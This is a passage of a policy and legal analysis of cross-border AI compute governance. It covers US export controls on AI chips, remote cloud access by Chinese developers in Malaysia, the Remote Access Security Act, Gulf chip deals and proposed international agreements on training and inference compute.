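The United States can also cut off the supply of models, and a threat to exclude a model from Europe has little force while the developer's own government is keeping it out. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that the Commission began assessing the effects on European users and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The New Indian Express reports that American export orders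 delayed the EU's own testing of Mythos by months, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

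## US export controls and AI chips rented across borders

The United States can withhold chips as well as finished models. American companies design most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, and American law puts conditions on those chips that still apply after a foreign company buys them. American companies also run many of the data centres abroad that house these chips. The United States therefore has some control over compute in other countries without having to enforce any of the host states' rules in return.

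### How the law follows a chip after sale

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It regulates exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur may therefore need permission from BIS to sell a server to another company in the same city.

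According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), US export controls cover everything in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, foreign goods with enough American content, and some foreign goods made directly with American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them manufactured in Taiwan. Because of the last category, Nvidia cannot avoid the controls by shipping chips straight from the factory.

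The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it added a licence requirement for chips sent to other countries for entities headquartered in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. In one respect, the rules are stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in China case by case, but it still presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants the same chip in a third country.

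### Why renting a chip was not an export

When a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Malaysia, data and instructions cross borders but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS considered similar services in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it concluded that a company providing computing capacity was not the exporter of data its customer produced and sent abroad. In 2011 it added that such a provider did not need export licences for its foreign IT staff. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use software online without downloading it was not an export of the software. Latham & Watkins point out that each opinion addressed particular facts and was not meant as a general rule for cloud computing.

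As a result, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. As of July 2026, American law still did not generally prohibit this, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Data centres were quickly built to meet the demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand quickly became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, though some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China.

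### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

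The rule regulates the movement of the chip or a change in its use, and still does not treat the rental as an export. If a data centre buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later decides to rent them to a Chinese developer, BIS regards the change as an in-country transfer, and the data centre needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

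A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a group of chips can do. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre passes the limit with 758 H100s, or with 334 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

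These are small clusters by current standards. At 40% of their peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 757 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Without a licence, a Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The limit works less well for inference. BIS adds up chips at separate sites only if a network links the sites into a single pool. Training a large model needs such a pool, but a company that only wants to answer users' requests could apparently rent 300 chips at each of several unconnected sites.

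BIS relies on chip suppliers to check data centres. A company selling chips must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. Nvidia and its distributors therefore do some of the inspection that a host state would carry out under a reciprocal arrangement.

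BIS also now maintains that chips were already "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was renting more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that these arrangements have therefore needed a licence since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable, and there is good reason to doubt them. In May 2026, BIS told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop their ongoing use of the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Members of Congress had also spent two years trying to pass a bill because they believed that BIS lacked this power.

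### A Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 2,000 B200 chips in a Malaysian-operated data centre in Johor, Malaysia, to train a language model. The chips total 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

Under American law, the operator needs a licence to provide this much computing power to a Chinese company. If it began doing so before the rule was published, it has until mid-February 2027 to get one. If it still has to buy the chips, a second rule applies. BIS now requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second rule as long as monthly reports are filed, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American operator in Johor could therefore buy the chips more easily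 than its Malaysian competitor, but it would need the same licence to rent them to the Chinese developer.

Malaysian law does not seem to forbid the rental. Malaysia controls strategic goods under a 2010 statute, and its trade ministry has added requirements for anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, but the chips in Johor stay where they are. The government does not know how many such arrangements exist. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators had not yet given his ministry details of their customers in China. An analyst said that nobody had previously required them to, and that most had promised their clients confidentiality. A company that only rents out floor space and power may not know who is using the machines. The government plans to make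 data centres declare chips that are under US export controls, and expects to put a bill before parliament in 2027.

Chinese law mostly regulates the data and the finished product. The developer may need a security assessment before it sends large amounts of personal information to Johor. If it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, China's rules on generative AI apply wherever the training took place. Chinese law also makes it riskier for the operator to comply with US export controls. If the operator cuts the developer off, the developer could try to sue it in China under the country's blocking laws, which would matter if the operator had assets there.

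If the operator carries on without a licence, BIS can deny it more chips and blacklist it, which cuts it off from other American technology. These threats are weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it wants, although it will eventually need replacements.

BIS also threatens the host state, warning that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider import restrictions and tighter controls on chips for the whole country. Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, and the government has promised to tell data centres not to serve companies on the American blacklist. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government will also notify 117 approved data centre projects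 of the American requirements once it officially receives them. This cooperation is close to enforcement on another state's behalf, although Malaysia has signed no treaty that obliges it to help.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the rental itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

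The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person to an item under American jurisdiction, through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The Secretary of Commerce must also have determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Most of this definition is very broad. A "foreign person" could be a Danish university or a Chinese army laboratory. Negligence is a low standard, and it applies to the person who gains access, so the definition might cover a customer who should have realised that a cloud service ran on controlled chips. Only the requirement that the Secretary find a serious risk narrows the definition much.

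The definition also covers chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese developer can rent 2,000 of them without the licence it would need in Johor. Leaving this gap open for long would be odd, since the concern is what the developer does with the computing power.

The bill would let the president control remote access under the export statute of 2018, and let the government require a licence for it. BIS could then license a rental agreement directly, without arguing that a chip had been transferred, which would give its policy a firmer legal basis. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, has said that BIS currently has "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access. A data centre challenging the November rule in court would probably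 cite his statement.

BIS would decide nearly everything else in later regulations, including which items to cover, which customers and uses to restrict, and whether to start from a presumption of approval or refusal. The Senate version gives some guidance, mentioning the training of models that could help people acquire weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct surveillance that undermines human rights. BIS could follow these examples and regulate only a few large training runs, or it could require licences for much of the ordinary cloud business.

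The bill has not become law. In June 2026 its sponsor, Mike Lawler, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. But support in the Senate went to three other chip measures, which Senator Banks's office listed in July in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). They cover sales of chips to China, sales of chipmaking equipment, and tracking where exported chips go. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to include them in the final defence bill. Tracking would help BIS catch smugglers, but a signal from a chip in Johor does not reveal who is renting it.

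As of late November, the Remote Access Security Act had passed only the House, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Unless the Senate passes it or negotiators add it to the defence bill, it will expire when the current Congress ends in January. The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal from June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

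### Chips for the Gulf states

The United States has sometimes asked host governments for promises before it sends chips. In 2024 BIS created a programme that let approved foreign data centres import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". The November rule, which abolished this programme, relies on licences for companies and threats against uncooperative states rather than on agreements between governments.

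The Gulf states negotiated their own terms. In May 2025 the White House announced that the United Arab Emirates would bring its national security rules closer to America's and prevent others from diverting American technology. The Emirates also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

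In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into its most trusted group of export partners. It was the first Arab country to join, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*. But the November rule still requires a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates unless everyone in the transaction is on a preapproved list, so BIS still decides which Emirati companies may receive the chips.

Both sides gain from these deals, but the deals are not reciprocal in the way Lessig's pact or the data access agreements are. The Emirates help to keep American chips away from China and receive chips in return, but they have gained no right to have an Emirati rule enforced in a data centre in Texas. In terms of the earlier calculation about Lessig's pact, the United States is compensating a host for its help, and only the United States can supply that compensation.

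This kind of exchange gives the United States more leverage than a reciprocal arrangement, in which a state can respond to a broken promise only by withdrawing its own help. If the host breaks its promises, the United States can stop the next shipment of chips, which hurts the host much more than it hurts the United States. The host has no similar threat, except perhaps to withhold investment or buy its chips from China.

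American conditions on chips could also undermine what a host state promises its customers. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law, for example, would let the country offer a Chinese company a data centre where Chinese law governs the company's data. If the chips were American, the company would still need US government approval to use many of them.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

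The United States can also regulate compute abroad when American companies run it. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much compute this covers. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for data centre projects in 193 countries, and checked each record by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth a total of $360 billion. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it had only supplied money or hardware.

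| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host state | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half of them by value. Richardson and colleagues combine this with another source's estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, the American government has a legal claim on 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76% of the world's computing capacity.

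They call this figure a rough approximation. They used investment as a substitute for computing capacity because few projects publish their number of chips, but a dollar buys more building work in some countries than in others, and large buyers get discounts. Many projects did not disclose their cost, and some were only plans. The 54% comes from a count of the very large data centres that cloud companies run, whose distribution may not match that of compute as a whole.

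The unknown operators could change the result a lot. If they were all American, the American share of foreign investment would be 84% instead of 48%, and the worldwide figure would rise to about 93%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the ones missing from the sample would mostly have Chinese operators, and including them would lower the figure. The data also stop in 2024, before much of the recent construction in the Gulf and Malaysia. The study is better evidence that American companies run a large part of the world's foreign compute than for any exact percentage.

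Richardson and colleagues also report that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value outside the United States. They add the American and Chinese shares to get this figure, but the Chinese share includes data centres in China, where a Chinese operator is not foreign. The true share for identified foreign operators must be a little lower.

### What the operator's nationality adds

Export controls on a chip are strongest before it is sold. Once a data centre has its chips, BIS can mainly threaten to block the next delivery. An operator controls machines that are already running. It can keep records of who uses them, check what a customer has told the government about a training run, and close the customer's account. If the United States wanted an American operator to stop the training run in Johor, it could order the company's head office in Seattle to stop it and fine the company if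 it refused. The United States would then be using coercion only on its own territory, as the Lotus judgment requires.

This method would also still work if the chip market changed. Every AI project in the study whose chips were known used American designs. If Chinese chips became good enough to replace them, export controls would matter less, but an American cloud company would still have to obey American law whatever chips it used.

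Orders to American operators reach only some data centres. As far as the data show, American companies do not operate the other 52% by value, and a customer who fears American orders can move to one of those. An American operator might also have to break Malaysian law to obey an American order, for example by cutting off a customer whose contract a Malaysian court would uphold. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host states, as it has done over access to data.

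Few other states have anything like this power. C's regulator cannot give orders to Amazon's head office. If C's market is too small to give it the kind of influence the EU has, C would have to persuade the United States to give the order. The United States might do so if it also feared the model, but it would have little reason to help enforce a medical-advice rule that it did not have itself.

### The objection from host states

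On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would let the United States require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not agree to any condition that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He said that if China imposed similar conditions on Chinese companies, that would be a matter for those companies.

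Anwar was talking about making chips rather than renting them, but his remark implies that each state may give orders only to its own companies in Malaysia. Under this rule, known as the nationality principle, the United States could control the training run in Johor if the operator were American, but BIS could not forbid a Malaysian operator to serve a Chinese customer.

BIS could answer that the Malaysian operator agreed to American conditions when it bought American chips. This argument is reasonable for the first buyer, who could have bought something else, but weaker for a company that bought the chips second-hand or before the conditions existed. To justify applying the conditions to such a company, the United States would have to cite a danger to its own security or the chips' American origin. Other states have long disputed that American origin is a valid ground, as Britain did over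 the Soviet gas pipeline.

Malaysia is in a weak position to insist. Data centres and cloud services made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that projects depending on Chinese demand are now at risk. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the American rule would cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The country could absorb that, but it would find it much harder to run a data centre industry without American chips. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted its semiconductor and electronics industries to advance.

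Governments often respond to this dependence by building data centres at home in the name of digital sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues warn that a data centre's location does not give the host state control if a foreign company runs it. A government can solve that problem by choosing a local operator, but it will still need a US licence if BIS decides that its country is a risk.

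## Proposed agreements on training and inference compute

States that lack America's hold over chips and cloud companies need help from host states to control compute abroad. Three proposals describe how governments could organise that help.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check on their largest customers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whole countries. The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction.

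| | Heim and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Cloud companies identify large customers and record their use of compute | States license large models, AI companies and data centres | States ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips in monitored sites |
| Who checks | Cloud companies, under government supervision | National regulators, which an international body audits | Inspectors at the site, including Americans and Chinese |
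| Sanction on a company | Loss of access to compute | Penalties or loss of its licence | The state where it operates must halt the run |
| Sanction on a state | Loss of access to advanced chips | Bans on its AI products and on chip sales to it | Trade sanctions at first, and military action as a last resort |

### Cloud companies that check their customers

Heim and colleagues compare a cloud company to a bank, which must identify its customers, keep records and stop illegal payments. They would impose similar duties on cloud companies, but only for customers who rent enough compute to train a leading model.

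One proposal builds on the 2023 US executive order, which required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would extend the checks to American customers and let the government order a cloud company to halt a training run that broke the rules.

Allied governments might object if cloud companies sent every report on foreign customers to the US government. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect these reports to cause similar problems. They suggest that a company could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. The US government could make this conditional on receiving some of the information.

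Suppose a German developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company. The cloud company would report to Berlin, and Berlin would share part of the report with Washington. Malaysia, the host state, would have no role. The arrangement is reciprocal only between the customer's state and the cloud company's state. State C's regulator, worried about people using the model there, would learn nothing unless Berlin or Washington chose to tell it.

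Some cloud companies would make poor inspectors. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues accept that in these cases both the cloud company and the developer may gain from a false report, and they propose spot checks and a whistleblower scheme.

The executive order no longer applies, and the customer screening under the November export rule serves a different purpose. For inference, Ansari finds that the big AI services identify account holders and can trace their requests, which is less than the full identity check a bank must make.

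### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues borrow much of their design from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but leaves it to its members to ground planes. If a country falls short of the standards, the US aviation authority can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

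An International AI Organization would audit states in the same way. To earn a certificate, a state might need a law requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. A licensed data centre could not rent compute to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project.

If the company from A began an unlicensed training run in B, B's regulator would order the data centre to stop serving it. As under Lessig's pact, B's courts would apply B's own law. But members of this organization would enforce one minimum standard instead of different national rules. C could get help enforcing a safety test that the members had adopted together, but not a rule on medical advice that only C had passed.

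Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from a state without a certificate, and could refuse to sell that state chips. In a stronger version of the proposal, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement takes political effort, so governments often leave it to others. If the bans were already law, a government would have to make an effort to avoid punishing the offender. Trager and colleagues admit that this version could unravel if a few large markets left.

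The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can find out where a factory assembled a car, but not whether engineers designed its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country. The proposal concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods and leaves the solution to future export control frameworks. The ban, like the EU's AI Act, would also not apply to a developer that sells nothing abroad.

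Any state could ask the organization to monitor AI companies on its behalf, and the state would impose the penalties itself. This would give small host states some practical help. It might suit Malaysia, whose trade ministry did not know which Chinese customers its data centres were serving.

Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. By late 2026 governments had not created the organization. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that a minimum standard would be hard to write, because the twenty jurisdictions cover nearly the same subjects but differ in almost everything else.

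### The draft treaty against superintelligence

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit some developers had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors would see their code and training data. Within 120 days, states would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside, but at half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic it would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit.

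An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each monitored run in person at the data centre. Any member could request a surprise inspection of another member's site, which the council would have to approve unanimously. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

These arrangements are far from reciprocal. If Malaysia joined, a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for a training run in Johor, while Malaysia would have no say over a run in Virginia. The United States and China could each veto surprise inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries dominate AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that their intelligence services would watch each other anyway. They would also allow other powerful states to join the council. An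 ordinary host state would gain the right to keep using AI chips under supervision, and protection from a danger it might consider worse than losing control over its computers.

If a member breaks the rules, the council can demand more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members may sabotage or destroy the hardware, even in a state that never signed. By joining the treaty, members would give the consent that the Lotus judgment requires, although few governments would agree in advance to a military strike on their own territory. States outside the treaty have not consented, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and stretches it to cover pre-emptive attacks, a reading that many states would reject.

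No government has adopted the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and suggested that states begin with transparency measures and add the stricter duties in stages.

### A training run split among four host states

All three proposals rely on thresholds in FLOP, and a developer could try to stay below them by spreading a run over several countries. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run uses 40% of that speed, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and the developer needs about 32,000 chips. (Heim and colleagues give a figure of 60,000 H100s for such a run at 34% use, but the chip's published speed implies about 38,000.)

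Suppose the developer rents 8,000 chips in each of four host states. Each host records 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of a 10^26 reporting threshold. Nobody has to report anything unless the hosts pool their records by customer, which brings the total to the threshold.

The developer could instead use all 32,000 chips in one country for about 22 days, then move the partly trained model to the next country and continue there. Each host again sees 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but it also sees 32,000 chips working for one customer, which is why Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to measure the rate of use as well as the total. The host can calculate that the customer would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at that rate, and report the run immediately. This test is weaker when four clusters work at the same time, because each cluster of 8,000 chips would take a year to reach the threshold alone.

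Moving a training run from country to country is probably easier than splitting it between countries, since chips that train a model together normally have to be close to each other. However, Ansari describes newer training methods that need much less communication between sites. Cloud companies already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so regular traffic between two clusters in different countries could reveal that they are working together.

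Pooled records would be useful only if the hosts kept them for customers well below the threshold. If they record every customer who uses more than 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to divide the run into at least 100 parts to stay out of the records. A developer could also use a different subsidiary in each country, so cloud companies would have to find out who owns each one and record the owner in the same way everywhere. An international organization could then add up the figures, or the cloud companies could compare them using methods that hide the names of other customers.

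Many possible hosts have no threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical threshold. The other eighteen jurisdictions would have to adopt a numerical threshold before they had one to pool.

The parties would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

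### What a host can check without reading customers' data

B can learn much about a training run from records that data centres keep for billing and maintenance. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time gives an upper limit on the compute a customer has used. Power consumption and counters on the chips narrow the estimate. Traffic between machines helps to distinguish training from answering users, because training usually requires chips to exchange much more data. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do all this without looking at a customer's code or data, but they accept that a customer might disguise one kind of work as another. The draft treaty could make disguise harder by restricting the speed of the connections between chips, so that they could answer users but not train a large model.

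None of these records shows which data the developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. The developer could prove both by doing the work in a sealed part of the hardware that produces a signed statement about it. H100 chips have this feature, but the technique still needs testing in commercial use.

B can therefore enforce a limit on compute more easily than a rule about a model's outputs. But C also has to trust B. Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring and controlling inference against different opponents. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against a state that ran its own servers, and 17 clearly inadequate. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements, since a second person checked only seven of the readiness ratings. The reasoning is still convincing, because nearly every method requires the cooperation of whoever runs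 the machines.

If C doubts B's honesty, it needs evidence from sources B does not control. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, so each 8,000-chip cluster in the example would be near the limit of detection. Their treaty would also offer asylum to employees who reported a secret training run.

### A clinic's chatbot and the region setting

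Some AI services let customers choose the region where inference runs. Suppose a clinic in C uses a chatbot from the company in A. C's law requires patients' questions to stay in C and forbids AI models from recommending drug doses. The clinic chooses a setting that confines processing to C. At the end of the month, the log lists 1,000 requests, all served through C.

According to Ansari, such a log shows where the service admitted a request and sent it, but not which hardware produced the answer. The log alone would not rule out that the company had used spare chips in B for 100 of the requests. The clinic may be able to enforce the company's promise as a contract, but it has no physical evidence of where the chips were. The available regions can also be broad. In May 2026, Anthropic's own service offered only the United States or the whole world, though customers could get narrower regions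 by using its models through a cloud company.

Even if all 1,000 requests stayed in C, the setting would not determine whose rules protected the patients. The survey distinguishes the state where the chips are from the home states of the cloud company and the chip maker, and the setting affects only where the chips are. An American cloud company, for instance, would still be subject to the CLOUD Act.

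The ban on recommending doses does not depend on where the chips are. The company has to make the model refuse, because running it in C does not by itself make it follow C's law.

For a rule about answers, B and C should therefore go by the user's location. C's regulator can test the chatbot by asking it about doses, and needs B's help only if the company ignores an order. For the rule that patients' questions must stay in C, the location of the chips matters, and C should want better proof than a log. Ansari expects that AI services could offer signed statements from sealed hardware within two or three years. These would show which model answered, but C would still need separate evidence of where the machine was.

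Some networks already split a single request among machines in several countries, so each state has power over only part of the work. When people run a published model at home, there is no cloud company to carry out checks.

### When a host state could refuse

B would want to be able to refuse some of C's requests. The agreements on police data suggest several grounds, such as free speech, fundamental rights and effects on people outside C. An agreement on compute would need others. B may use some of its chips for defence, which is one reason Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their proposal. The draft treaty covers these systems but allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. B would also have to protect developers' secrets from inspectors who might work for a rival government. B might also refuse a request if A, the company's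 home state, had given the company a conflicting order.

A general right to refuse on grounds of public policy would go too far, because C would get help only with rules that B already liked. B could instead keep a broad right to refuse rules that C later passed on its own. It would have no policy objection to a compute threshold in the agreement itself, because it accepted the threshold when it signed.

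B would also have to decide quickly. The run in the example performs about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If B took ten days to consider a request, as Ireland may under the EU's e-evidence regulation, the run would perform another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the meantime, which alone exceeds the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

B could order a pause in training while it decided. This does less harm than switching off a chatbot, because nobody is using the model yet and the developer can resume from a saved copy. But leaving 32,000 chips idle for ten days would cost about $15 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. B might reasonably ask C to pay this if C's request turned out to be unfounded.

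### Non-members and censorship

Customers who dislike the checks can rent chips in a state that has not joined. Heim and colleagues worry that some governments would offer lax rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes. Each customer who leaves reduces what the members gain from the agreement, as in the calculation about Lessig's pact. Heim and colleagues discuss denying advanced chips to such states, but this works only while the members control the supply. Scher and colleagues would also stop chip sales to non-members, but would let them rent chips in member states under supervision, which gives them less reason to build their own data centres.

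A member government could also misuse an agreement. It could use the records that reveal large training runs to learn which foreign groups are renting compute, and it could silence one of them by closing its account. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese companies must assist their country's intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the United States used a surveillance law to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

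Rules about inference carry a greater risk of censorship than limits on training, because a rule about a model's answers cannot be neutral about their content. A training threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies equally to a model that praises a government and one that mocks it. Under an inference rule, however, state C might call criticism of its president dangerous misinformation and ask state B to block it.

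Requiring approval for individual training runs carries some of the same risk. Under the draft treaty, inspectors can see all the training data, and either the American or the Chinese inspector may withhold approval. The draft does not limit their reasons, so a Chinese inspector could hold up a model until the developer removed texts about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A list of permitted reasons would make this harder.

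### The position in late 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Of the recent American proposals, this is the most relevant to compute abroad, because such tools would have to work in more than one country. But detecting a training run does not by itself oblige the host state to stop it.

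In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

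These measures would regulate developers rather than host states. If Congress enacted them, the United States could apply them to an American company's training run in Johor through the company's head office. They would not require Malaysia to do anything, and they would not apply to a Chinese developer that rented chips in Johor from a Malaysian operator.

The EU wants a global agreement. In November, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Uuk's summary. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress but expected it to take time. The policy groups that want the EU to verify developers' use of compute have also asked it to support Canada's proposal for an international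 Technology Stability Board for AI.

Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again. That is a good reason for states to share information, and perhaps to help investigate each other's incidents. In the remarks and letter that Uuk reports, neither Virkkunen nor the policy groups asked a host state to enforce another state's rules on local servers.
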